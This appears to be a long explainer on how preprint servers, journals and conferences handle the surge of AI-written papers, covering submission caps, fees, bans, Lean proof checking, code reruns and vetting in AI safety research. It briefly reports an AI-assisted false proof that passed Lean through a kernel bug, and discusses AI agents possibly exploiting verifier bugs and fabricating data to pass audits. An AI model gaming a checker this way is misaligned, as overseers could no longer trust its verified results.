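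The third rule, from May, bans authors for one year if they submit AI output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps to run arXiv, said a ban would require "incontrovertible evidence". His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and a leftover chatbot note telling the author to replace a table's made-up data with real numbers. After the year, banned authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. This restriction could hurt authors who use arXiv to publish quickly more than the ban does.

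Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month, across all subjects. According to the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024. In arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the monthly cap a "stopgap". Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause trouble, and moderators dealt with them individually.

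| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

About 300 volunteers moderate arXiv's submissions, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). In September, that meant about 135 papers each. At the pace arXiv describes as typical, ten papers in ten minutes, each volunteer would need a little over two hours for the month's papers, so the strain probably comes from papers that need a closer look and from crowded fields. September's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. In a statement quoted by Gault, Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate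 share of moderators' time.

### What one month can show

October's record count, reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), may not mean the cap failed. Submissions had been growing by an average of about 2.8% a month for two years, and at that rate October's total would have been about 41,500 without any cap. The actual figure was only about 640 higher. October's extra day compared with September could explain that difference, as could a few conference deadlines.

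arXiv applied the cap to every field on the same day, so there is no unaffected field to compare. Even a cap that everyone obeyed might barely change the total. Suppose 500 people would each have sent six papers in October. The cap would have held back 2,000 papers, and less than two months of normal growth would hide the drop. Some of those papers would also turn up in November, when their authors could submit again.

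arXiv introduced the cap to save moderators' time, so figures for support tickets and waiting times would measure its success better than the total number of submissions. If the 2,000 missing papers were the ones that caused most of the work, moderators would notice the difference even if the total kept rising.

The cap is also easy to get round. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Five people who work together can post ten papers a month, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, points out that the same tactic works just as well for a paper mill.

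### Which authors a paper should count against

Other venues close this loophole by counting each paper towards every author's limit. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) received 45–50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. JPART (2026) attributes most of the growth to generative AI. Under a one-year trial that began in July, authors must normally stop for the year after three submissions or two desk rejections, whichever comes first. For 2026 only, the limits are four submissions and three desk rejections.

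The limit on desk rejections makes the cap stricter for people who send weak papers. Suppose an author waits for each decision before submitting again. If 80% of the author's papers are desk-rejected, the author has a 36% chance of being allowed a third submission (1 − 0.8²). If 30% are desk-rejected, the chance is 91%.

*How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists several caps on submissions per author. The database conference VLDB allows each author at most two papers a month and twelve a year, while the computer vision conference CVPR allows 25 for its annual meeting.

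Counting a paper against every author's limit can hurt people who have submitted very little. If a professor has 26 papers at a conference with a limit of 25, each written with a different student who has no other submission, the conference has to reject some student's only paper. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that when more than three authors are involved, a conference can't always enforce a limit without harming authors who kept to it. Some conferences make this worse by rejecting the excess papers in order of their ID numbers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for choosing which papers to reject, and finds that it could avoid up to 19% of unnecessary rejections in 11 years of ICLR data.

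### An annual budget

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) uses a compromise that Shah devised. Each author has an annual budget of 2, and every author of a paper has to pay for it. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ)

A paper uses less of each author's budget when it has more authors, and the journal chooses *p* to set how quickly that amount falls. If *p* is 0, the amount is 1/*a*. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* let an author submit either two solo papers a year or nine with nine authors each. For nine such papers to use up a budget of 2, the sum in the brackets must be 4.5, which makes *p* about 0.54. Reviewers, and the action editors who manage reviews, get a budget of 4.

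| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and action editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

Authors could exploit this by adding people who did no work. In Shah's model, the lead author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit. A lead author would therefore earn 2 units of credit from two solo papers, but about 3.2 from nine papers with eight extra names on each. Shah's rule prevents this only if *p* is 1, which would limit authors to five nine-author papers a year. TMLR chose to be more generous to large teams.

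The loophole is smaller than it looks because the eight extra people use up their budgets too. Nine people could submit 18 papers a year if they wrote separately, but only nine if they put all their names on every paper. Padding the author list therefore adds to the journal's load only if the extra authors wouldn't have used their own budgets or don't exist.

### What a fee would have to be

A fee lets authors submit as many papers as they think are worth the money. They have no reason to submit a paper once the fee plus the cost of producing and submitting it exceeds the value of acceptance multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

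Suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 and an AI-written paper costs $50 in computing and the author's time. With no fee, the paper is worth submitting if it has more than a 1% chance of acceptance. A $100 fee raises that cut-off to 3%, and a $200 fee raises it to 5%. An author whose paper has a 40% chance can expect $2,000 from submitting it, so a $200 fee won't deter them.

A refundable deposit can cost good authors much less than a nonrefundable fee. Suppose the venue keeps the deposit only if it desk-rejects the paper, which happens to 80% of weak papers and 10% of sound ones. If it takes an expected loss of $200 to deter someone from submitting a weak paper with a 5% chance of eventual acceptance, the deposit would have to be $250. Someone submitting a sound paper would expect to lose only $25.

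But that author still needs to have $250. A large laboratory would hardly notice the expense, while a student without a grant might be unable to submit even an excellent paper. Neil Clarke rejected a submission fee at Clarkesworld for this reason. The fee also fails to deter people who have a lot to gain. If a promotion depends on the paper and acceptance is worth $20,000, the same weak paper is still worth sending until the fee reaches $950.

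Waivers would help authors with little money, though someone would have to check who qualifies. Fees also affect the venue's incentives. A venue that keeps the deposits on rejected papers earns more by rejecting them, and one that charges a flat fee earns more by attracting hopeless submissions.

IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, charged $100 for each submission to its 2026 meeting except "primary papers", which are papers with no author on another submission (*Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025). A newcomer with a single paper therefore paid nothing, unless a co-author had submitted something else. IJCAI used the proceeds to reduce registration fees for some reviewers. If each paper takes three reviewers two hours each, $100 comes to about $17 per hour of reviewing, more than reviewers are usually paid.

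Nobody seems to have measured how many papers the fee deterred. In the example above, a $100 fee stops only papers with less than a 3% chance of acceptance. A paper mill could also avoid the fee by putting different names on every submission, so that they all count as primary.

### Paying with reviews

A venue can ask authors to review papers instead of charging them a fee. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language technology conferences, asks people who submit a lot to review proportionally more, and can desk-reject their papers if they don't, according to Shah. If every paper needs three reviews of two hours each, a lone author who submits ten papers would have to do 60 hours of reviewing, while three co-authors with one paper would have to do two hours each.

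Requiring authors to review is fairer to people without money than charging a fee, and it increases review capacity as submissions rise. But it relies on authors being competent to review, and those who submit weak papers may not be. Authors can also have a chatbot write their reviews, as 506 of ICML's reviewers did despite agreeing not to. If an author can produce a passable review in five minutes, 30 reviews take two and a half hours instead of 60, and the area chairs have 30 more bad reviews to deal with.

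TMLR rewards reviewers by doubling their submission budget, and the extra papers need roughly as much reviewing as the reviewers do. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* set the default at six reviews a year. A reviewer may submit two extra solo papers, and the journal normally sends each paper to at least three reviewers, so the two papers normally need at least six reviews. The reviewer pool is full for now, according to the same page, so newcomers may not be able to join it. They can volunteer to review a particular paper, but that doesn't put them in the pool.

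### Publishing the rejections

A venue could also publish rejected papers with their authors' names, to embarrass people who send bad work. TMLR does a milder version of this, keeping rejected and withdrawn papers online but letting the authors stay anonymous. It never publishes desk-rejected papers, which presumably include the worst ones. Authors who resubmit a rejected paper have to link to the earlier version and describe what they changed. This is useful even without names, because they can't pretend that nobody has criticised the paper before.

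Publicly naming everyone whose paper is rejected would punish many people for bad luck. Judging by the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a different committee would have accepted roughly one in seven of the rejected papers. The threat would also worry students with an unusual idea more than a paper mill's customers, who care mainly about getting published. At the curl project, public shaming had only a small effect.

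### Bans and the chance of getting caught

A ban deters people only if it is likely enough to happen. Suppose it takes ten hours to check an AI-written paper properly, and a year's ban would be as bad for the author as losing 200 hours of work. An author who weighed only the hours would check the paper if the chance of getting caught for not checking were above 5%. If the chance were 1%, the ban would have to be as bad as losing 1,000 hours to have the same effect.

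Authors can reduce that chance under arXiv's rule by spending perhaps an hour deleting the chatbot's remarks and confirming that every reference exists, without checking any of the results. The ban therefore mostly deters carelessness that leaves obvious evidence. Its advantage over AI-text detectors is that it shouldn't catch many people who wrote their own papers, since an unusual style isn't enough to trigger it.

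The risk of a ban grows with the number of unchecked papers an author submits. If each one has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an author who submits 20 has a 64% chance of being banned (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bans may therefore have more effect on the few authors who cause most of the work than on someone who submits one unchecked paper.

A ban works only if the banned author can't come back under another name. If opening a new account takes an hour, a year's ban delays the author by only about an hour. Bans failed at curl because people could return the next day. arXiv makes returning harder by requiring an established author to endorse each new account, but some established authors may be willing to sell endorsements, as paper mills sell authorship.

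Quotas have the same weakness. Suppose a false identity costs $240 to set up and survives for a year. Under arXiv's cap, that identity can make 24 submissions, which adds $10 to the cost of each. At TMLR, it can submit only two solo papers, which adds $120 to each. TMLR requires all authors to have an active profile on OpenReview, the site where it manages reviews, and warns that duplicate accounts may lead to a lifetime ban. Checking passports or university records would make false identities more expensive, but would also make submitting harder for honest people who lack the right documents.

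### Objections from newcomers and prolific authors

The endorsement rule is hardest on people who don't know anyone on arXiv, such as independent researchers and staff at universities where few people post there. Even if their work is sound, they may struggle to find someone to vouch for it. The rule on surveys and position papers also means that a student whose first paper is a survey may have to wait months for a journal to accept it before they can post it.

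Quotas can help some newcomers, because moderators have more time for them when prolific authors submit less. Dietterich makes a similar argument for the cap, saying that good papers can wait days or weeks because moderators are busy with bad ones. Freeing moderators' time doesn't help someone who can't get an endorsement, but the endorsement requirement applies only to new authors, and the survey rule covers only two kinds of paper in one field.

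Avasthi objects to the cap mainly on behalf of people who produce a lot of honest work, and argues that if a small group causes the problem, arXiv should restrict that group. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but the cap applies equally to fields that grew much less. It affects students posting thesis chapters and laboratories that finish three papers at once after two years of work. Because rejected papers count towards the cap, authors have a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike.

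The first point is a good one, since arXiv's moderators already had the power to limit individual authors. A common rule is easier to apply and harder to dispute, but it restricts people who have done nothing wrong. The harm to most of them is probably small. A laboratory with three papers can ask a second author to submit one of them. A student with five chapters could post two in late October, two in mid-November and the last at the start of December. The rule most harms people who work alone and regularly finish more than two papers a month. Very few people did so before AI, but more probably will.

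Avasthi also thinks scientists should share small, unfinished results, such as a single figure or a failed experiment, and that AI will help them produce far more. arXiv wants complete papers and complains about thin ones and studies split into several articles. Avasthi's approach would get useful results to other researchers sooner, but under the present system a moderator would still have to review every item. arXiv could switch to automated checks, as Avasthi proposes, or find another place for small results.

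Cutts, by contrast, suggests that slowing down publication might be good for science, and compares this to a pen-pal app that delays letters according to how far they have to travel. The delay led Cutts to write less often and think more about each letter. Authors might likewise combine several small papers into a better one. But people choose that app because they like writing slowly, while many researchers publish quickly because their jobs depend on it. If arXiv limits submissions, they can still send the extra papers elsewhere.

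The other option for an overwhelmed server is to stop accepting submissions. The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, indefinitely paused submissions to its general preprint server, OSF Preprints, in August 2025. arXiv's limit of two papers a month is less restrictive, though Avasthi notes that arXiv hasn't set any conditions for lifting it.

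## Checking the work instead of the text

Caps, fees and bans can reduce the number of submissions, but they don't show which of the remaining ones are sound. To find out, a venue has to check the proof, code, data or experiment behind the paper. This is easiest in mathematics, because a program can do most of the checking.

### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. No mathematician has time to check every result they rely on. Lean eases this problem, which *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library that *What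 mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts at nearly 300,000 theorems.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog suggests four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile? Lean checks the proof as it compiles.
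3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms? An author could otherwise add the theorem itself as an axiom.
4. Does a second, independent kernel agree?

A computer can answer the last three, though it may need to be a powerful one. Buzzard needed 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long.

A person usually has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim. Fermat's theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so an author who forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will never accept a proof of it, so the slip does little harm. A slip that makes the theorem too easy to prove is worse. If a theorem is about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof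 of any conclusion about them, because there are no such numbers.

Authors can also overstate their results. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, covering 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000.

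OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals came from a single error, and a random error would have occurred in a paper without code more than half the time. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that a wrong sign would have made a later step fail, and Lean would have rejected the proof.

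A paper's Lean code may not cover its main result, however. In about 38 of the 290 cases with code, or 13%, the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. In November the Xena Project noted that nobody had yet checked many of the papers against all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect that any would fail.

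Some statements are much easier to check than others. OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain strip. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it in 43.1 million lines in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Confirming that Lean proved the right theorem requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The project also found a flaw in a published argument that human readers had accepted.

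### What Lean can miss

Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*), and an unrelated bug let it past an older version of an independent checker too. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and one of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to its creator (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. A bug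 is therefore now unlikely to let a false theorem through, especially if several kernels agree.

Lean also checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. A model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument, and Lean will accept the new argument if it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. The theorem holds if its formal statement is right, but a reader who borrows a step from the written version is relying on something Lean hasn't checked.

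Lean also can't check whether the authors followed academic norms. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians complained that OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

A more basic objection is that correctness was never the main bottleneck. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, which takes a lot of attention. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because mathematicians don't have enough attention to give it. They are right that a proof checker can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. But this release was fairly easy to sort, because the model had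 worked on about 4,000 existing problems whose importance mathematicians could already judge. Within four days, Leech and colleagues had picked out at least three results they considered worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Sorting will be harder when models choose their own problems.

### Rerunning code and reading raw data

No tool can check an empirical paper the way Lean checks a proof, but a journal can rerun the paper's analysis. The American Economic Association has done this for its journals since 2019. A rerun catches tables that don't match the code's output, as well as missing steps. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) reran more than 9,000 files that researchers had written in the statistics language R and deposited in a Harvard archive. The first time, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after some automatic repairs. Brodeur and colleagues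 (2024) got better results with 110 papers from economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. They could reproduce more than 85% of the papers, but found coding errors in about a quarter.

Rerunning a paper's code takes computing time and perhaps a few hours of skilled work, though an AI agent can now do much of that work. Code and logs also allow other checks. The AI auditor described earlier did little better than guessing until it had them.

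A fabricator can pass by inventing the data file and writing code that analyses it correctly, because the code will produce the same table every time. A journal must therefore check the data too. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 44% of those with a spreadsheet of individual patients contained false data, compared with 2% of those without one. Repeated blocks of numbers were a typical sign. Carlisle sometimes asked for a spreadsheet because a trial already looked suspicious, so 44% far overstates the rate for trials in general. Still, many of the trials he flagged would have looked normal from their averages alone.

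Editors can sometimes screen submissions just by asking for the raw data. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, who edited the journal *Molecular Brain*, requested it for 41 manuscripts before he would send them to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Some authors may have kept poor records or lacked permission to share them, but the request took Miyakawa only a few minutes.

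AI can also fabricate raw data. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 invent a dataset for a trial comparing two eye operations. Specialists who examined it for *Nature* found that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that patients' eyesight before the operation didn't predict their eyesight afterwards. A fabricator who knows about these tests can tell a current model to produce data that passes them. The journal would then need records that the author doesn't control, such as a hospital's own files.

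### Replication and registered reports

A replication repeats a study with new data, so it can expose invented results as well as ones that arose by chance. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. A cancer biology project planned to repeat 193 experiments but had completed only 50 when it finished in 2021, after eight years and about $2 million. Each completed experiment cost roughly $40,000, while the AI Scientist could generate a paper for about $15.

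Replications can also mislead. If a real effect has an 80% chance of showing up in a repeat study, one in five honest papers reporting such an effect will fail to replicate. A fabricator can pass by inventing data for an effect that exists. The easiest way for a fabricator to avoid being caught is to claim something that nobody will bother to repeat, and few papers of any kind get replicated.

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before the authors collect any data. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, as long as the authors follow the plan. Authors can't then run 20 analyses and report the best one, and they have less reason to invent an exciting result. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Registered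 reports include more replications of doubtful findings, which may account for part of this gap.

The format adds a second round of review and several months' delay. Once publication is promised, a fabricator could claim to follow the plan and invent the data. A researcher could also run the study first and then submit a "plan" for it, which is much easier in computer science, where an AI agent can finish the experiment overnight. Registration therefore works best when the data can't exist yet, for example because a survey company will collect them next year. Journals that offer it will also receive more AI-written plans, which are as hard to judge as grant applications.

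### Papers built on public datasets

AI has made it especially easy to produce papers that link one factor to one disease in a free dataset, such as the NHANES health survey. Suppose someone tests 1,000 pairs of factors and diseases that have no real connection. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 50 will look like discoveries, enough for 50 papers with real data and working code.

The publisher Frontiers now requires authors to add a new experiment or further data from their own institution if their paper contains only bioinformatics, calculations on public data, or Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic differences to look for causes. Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a single year as simple queries of public data, including more than 3,000 that used NHANES, according to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by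 MedPage Today.

New data are a good test of chance findings. If each of the 50 had to reach the same threshold in an independent dataset, only two or three would. Requiring new data also cancels most of the time AI saves, because someone has to do an experiment. But it replaces data that anyone can download with data from a single institution, which are easier to invent, and it shuts out honest researchers who have no laboratory. For surveys that run every few years, a journal could instead repeat the authors' analysis on data from a different year. This would cost very little, and the authors couldn't tamper with the data.

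### Programs that look for mistakes

Programs have long looked for specific errors in papers. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number, for example, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. A program called statcheck recalculates the significance of results from the other numbers in the text. Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran it on psychology papers published since 1985 and found at least one inconsistency in half of them. In one in eight papers, an inconsistency might have changed a conclusion.

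Language models can look for a wider range of errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to check published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. Experts reviewed 316 of its findings and confirmed 263 (83%). Most of the mistakes were minor.

Precision doesn't show how many errors a tool misses. To measure that, testers need papers with known errors, and they calculate recall, the share of those errors that the tool finds. In the 2025 test on 91 confirmed errors mentioned earlier, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21% and a precision of 6%. The precision was so low partly because the test counted every finding not on its list as wrong, even if it was a real error that nobody had reported. The low recall is more worrying, although o3 is now old.

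A flag that points to a specific error is easier to trust than an overall score because a person can check it without reviewing the whole paper. An editor who doubts a score of 4 out of 10 can only ask for another review. If each flag takes ten minutes to check and 83% of a tool's flags are correct, an editor spends about 12 minutes per real error. If only 6% are correct, the editor spends nearly three hours per real error and would soon stop checking. The author can also answer a specific criticism or correct the mistake.

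However, a clean report doesn't show that a paper is sound. Fabricators can run the same tools before they submit, and an invented dataset with correctly calculated averages will pass many of them. AI also makes it easier to dispute an accusation. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates suspicious papers, says it is no longer possible to tell real research from fake. 康 reports that authors can now generate long rebuttals to allegations of fraud, which investigators then have to read.

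### Whether checking is getting cheaper

In mathematics, the effort needed to check work has fallen about as much as the effort needed to write it. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, says it took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Once a formal proof exists, checking it takes very little time. De Moura says Con-leche can recheck the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

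Ordinary mathematicians benefit too. Taylor, who had little programming experience, reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that ten hours of classes were enough preparation to confirm that AI had formalised the right statements. More than a dozen colleagues have since verified papers in Lean. Verifying papers this way requires a subscription to a leading AI model, and it is harder in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions.

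Elsewhere, AI has made it easier to rerun code and find inconsistencies, but not to find out what happened in a laboratory. Cells still take as long to grow, and a five-year trial still takes five years to repeat. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that validating evidence still takes substantial resources, while papers and reviews have become easy to generate.

### Version histories and interviews

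If a venue can't check the result, it can ask how the authors produced it. NeurIPS did this with 123 position papers that its AI-text detector had flagged but that fell short of outright rejection. The authors had to link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and mark three checkpoints:

- a "pre-AI" version, to show that they had developed the substance themselves
- a "post-AI" version, saved right after the largest AI edits
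- the paper as submitted

They also had to show that AI had added no new substance, and use their later edits to prove that they had verified its text. The chairs expect such records to become standard.

The request probably worked best the first time, because authors couldn't create a backdated online history. Next year, someone could generate a rough draft with a chatbot, type it in over a few weeks as the "pre-AI" version, and have the chatbot polish it openly. An AI agent could do the typing. Some honest authors would fail the check because they work offline or overwrite old files. And for an empirical paper, even a genuine history shows only how the text developed. Timestamped files from a shared instrument or a computing provider are better evidence because the author would need someone else's help to forge them.

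An editor could also question authors in a 20-minute call, asking why they chose a particular control group or what went wrong during the study, or having them change one setting in the analysis and run it again. This should expose people who bought their paper or never read it. A fabricator who knows the invented study well could still pass, as could someone reading answers from a chatbot, but rerunning the analysis live is harder to fake. Nervous people and those working in a second language would be at a disadvantage.

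Calling authors about all 13,700 papers that reached a decision at ICLR 2026 would take more than 4,500 hours. Calling about a random 5% would take about 230 hours, and the chance of a call might deter some people from submitting work they can't explain. AI could also ask the questions. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University used a voice agent to give oral exams to 36 students for about $15 in total. A venue would still need a person to judge the doubtful cases.

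### Fields in order of how cheaply their claims can be checked

The costs below are rough estimates for checking one paper's main claim, starting with the cheapest.

| Field | How to check | Rough cost | What a checker still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a formal proof | Run a proof checker and read the statement | Minutes to hours | That the result matters |
| Software and algorithms | Run the program on new inputs, or reproduce the reported bug | Minutes to days | That it works on untested inputs |
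| Machine learning and analyses of public data | Rerun the code and try other data | Hours to weeks, more for large models | That authors reported all their attempts |
| Surveys and clinical trials | Inspect individual records and audit the source | Days to months | That the records are genuine, without an audit |
| Laboratory experiments | Repeat the experiment | Months, and tens of thousands of dollars | That a failed repeat wasn't the replicator's fault |
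| Fieldwork on one-off events | Look for other records or witnesses | Often impossible | Most of the observations |

Mathematics without a formal proof belongs further down, because an expert may need weeks to read a long argument. Position papers and philosophy don't fit the order, because experts may read an argument carefully and still disagree about whether it is sound.

A field can make its work easier to check by changing what authors submit. This happened in economics when leading journals began to require data and code, and it is happening in mathematics as more authors supply formal proofs. Laboratory sciences could do the same to some extent if instruments sent their readings straight to an independent archive. A checker could then confirm that someone had run an experiment, but not that the sample in the machine was the one described in the paper.

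## How AI safety research is vetted

AI safety researchers try to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Their field is awkward to vet because they use AI heavily, submissions are growing fast, and reviewers can't test many of their claims, which are about systems that don't exist yet.

### Who judges the work

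Alignment research has no main journal. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal describe four kinds of existing venue and, since they are proposing an alternative, concentrate on the weaknesses. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field. Machine learning conferences rush their reviewers and favour short-term gains in performance. Workshops attract some excellent papers but filter them poorly. Preprints, laboratories' own reports and forum posts appear fastest, but experts usually read only the most popular ones closely. The best-known forums are LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum, where readers vote and comment on posts.

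The rules on AI-written text vary a lot:

| Where | Who judges | Rule on AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Reviewers and area chairs | Desk rejection for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references |
| arXiv | Moderators | Authors must check it |
| LessWrong | Moderators, then readers | Authors must put it in labelled blocks |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Mostly readers | Authors must disclose it |
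| MATS fellowship | AI, then mentors | Banned unless a form allows it |
| Alignment journal (planned) | Paid reviewers | Allowed, but authors answer for every claim |

LessWrong's 2026 policy, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires text that a model wrote or substantially edited to go in a block that names the model. Software rejects a post if the rest of it scores too high on an AI-text detector, even if the author is an established user. The moderators argue that a post is a kind of testimony, so if a reader asks why the author is so confident of something, the answer shouldn't be that a model added the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. This objection applies even when the AI text is correct.

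Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected in the comments. He dictates drafts, has a model tidy them, and edits the result. He thought the rule would have put an off-putting label on several of his most widely read posts. The moderators replied that they hadn't been thinking of dictation, and that all of those posts scored zero on their detector. That settled Nanda's case, but it shows that the line is hard to draw. The policy's only guidance on what counts as "substantially" edited is "We'll know it when we see it."

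### A workshop's submissions and reviews

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. Their workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, only seven months later. The programme chairs are experts in the subject, but they often read an abstract three times and still didn't understand what it claimed. They ran every submission and review through the AI-text detector Pangram, closely following the method that NeurIPS used for its position papers.

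| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Papers with a single author | 9% | 24% |
| Papers whose first author had another first-author paper there | 6% | 19% |
| Reviews flagged as entirely AI-written | Almost none | 17% |

Single-author papers rose from about 13 to about 200, which accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's growth. One person was first author of six papers. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors contained more AI text than average. People may be using AI in place of co-authors, but a popular field also attracts newcomers who have nobody to work with. The chairs didn't try to separate AI's effect on submissions from the field's ordinary growth.

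Before sending papers to reviewers, the chairs used software to flag abstracts that looked heavily AI-written and to search for invented references. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 papers, only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references. They rejected no paper because of a detector score alone, which seems the right way to use a detector. But many weak papers still reached reviewers, who often complained about having to read them.

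The detector Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-written in over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers. Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most flagged text, and the other accepted papers fell in between. The desk-rejected papers were bound to score high because the chairs had used Pangram to find many of them. For the rest, the pattern could mean that authors who rely on AI do worse research, or that reviewers dislike AI's writing style. Pangram measures only the style, so it can't show whether AI also designed the experiments.

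The reviews are more worrying, because AI-written ones gave heavily AI-written papers an average score of 3.82, while human-written ones gave them 3.08. On the 24 papers that had both kinds of review, the AI-written reviews scored the same paper 1.38 points higher on average. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the explanation that AI-written reviews went to better papers. But as at ICLR, people who leave their reviewing to AI may be more lenient.

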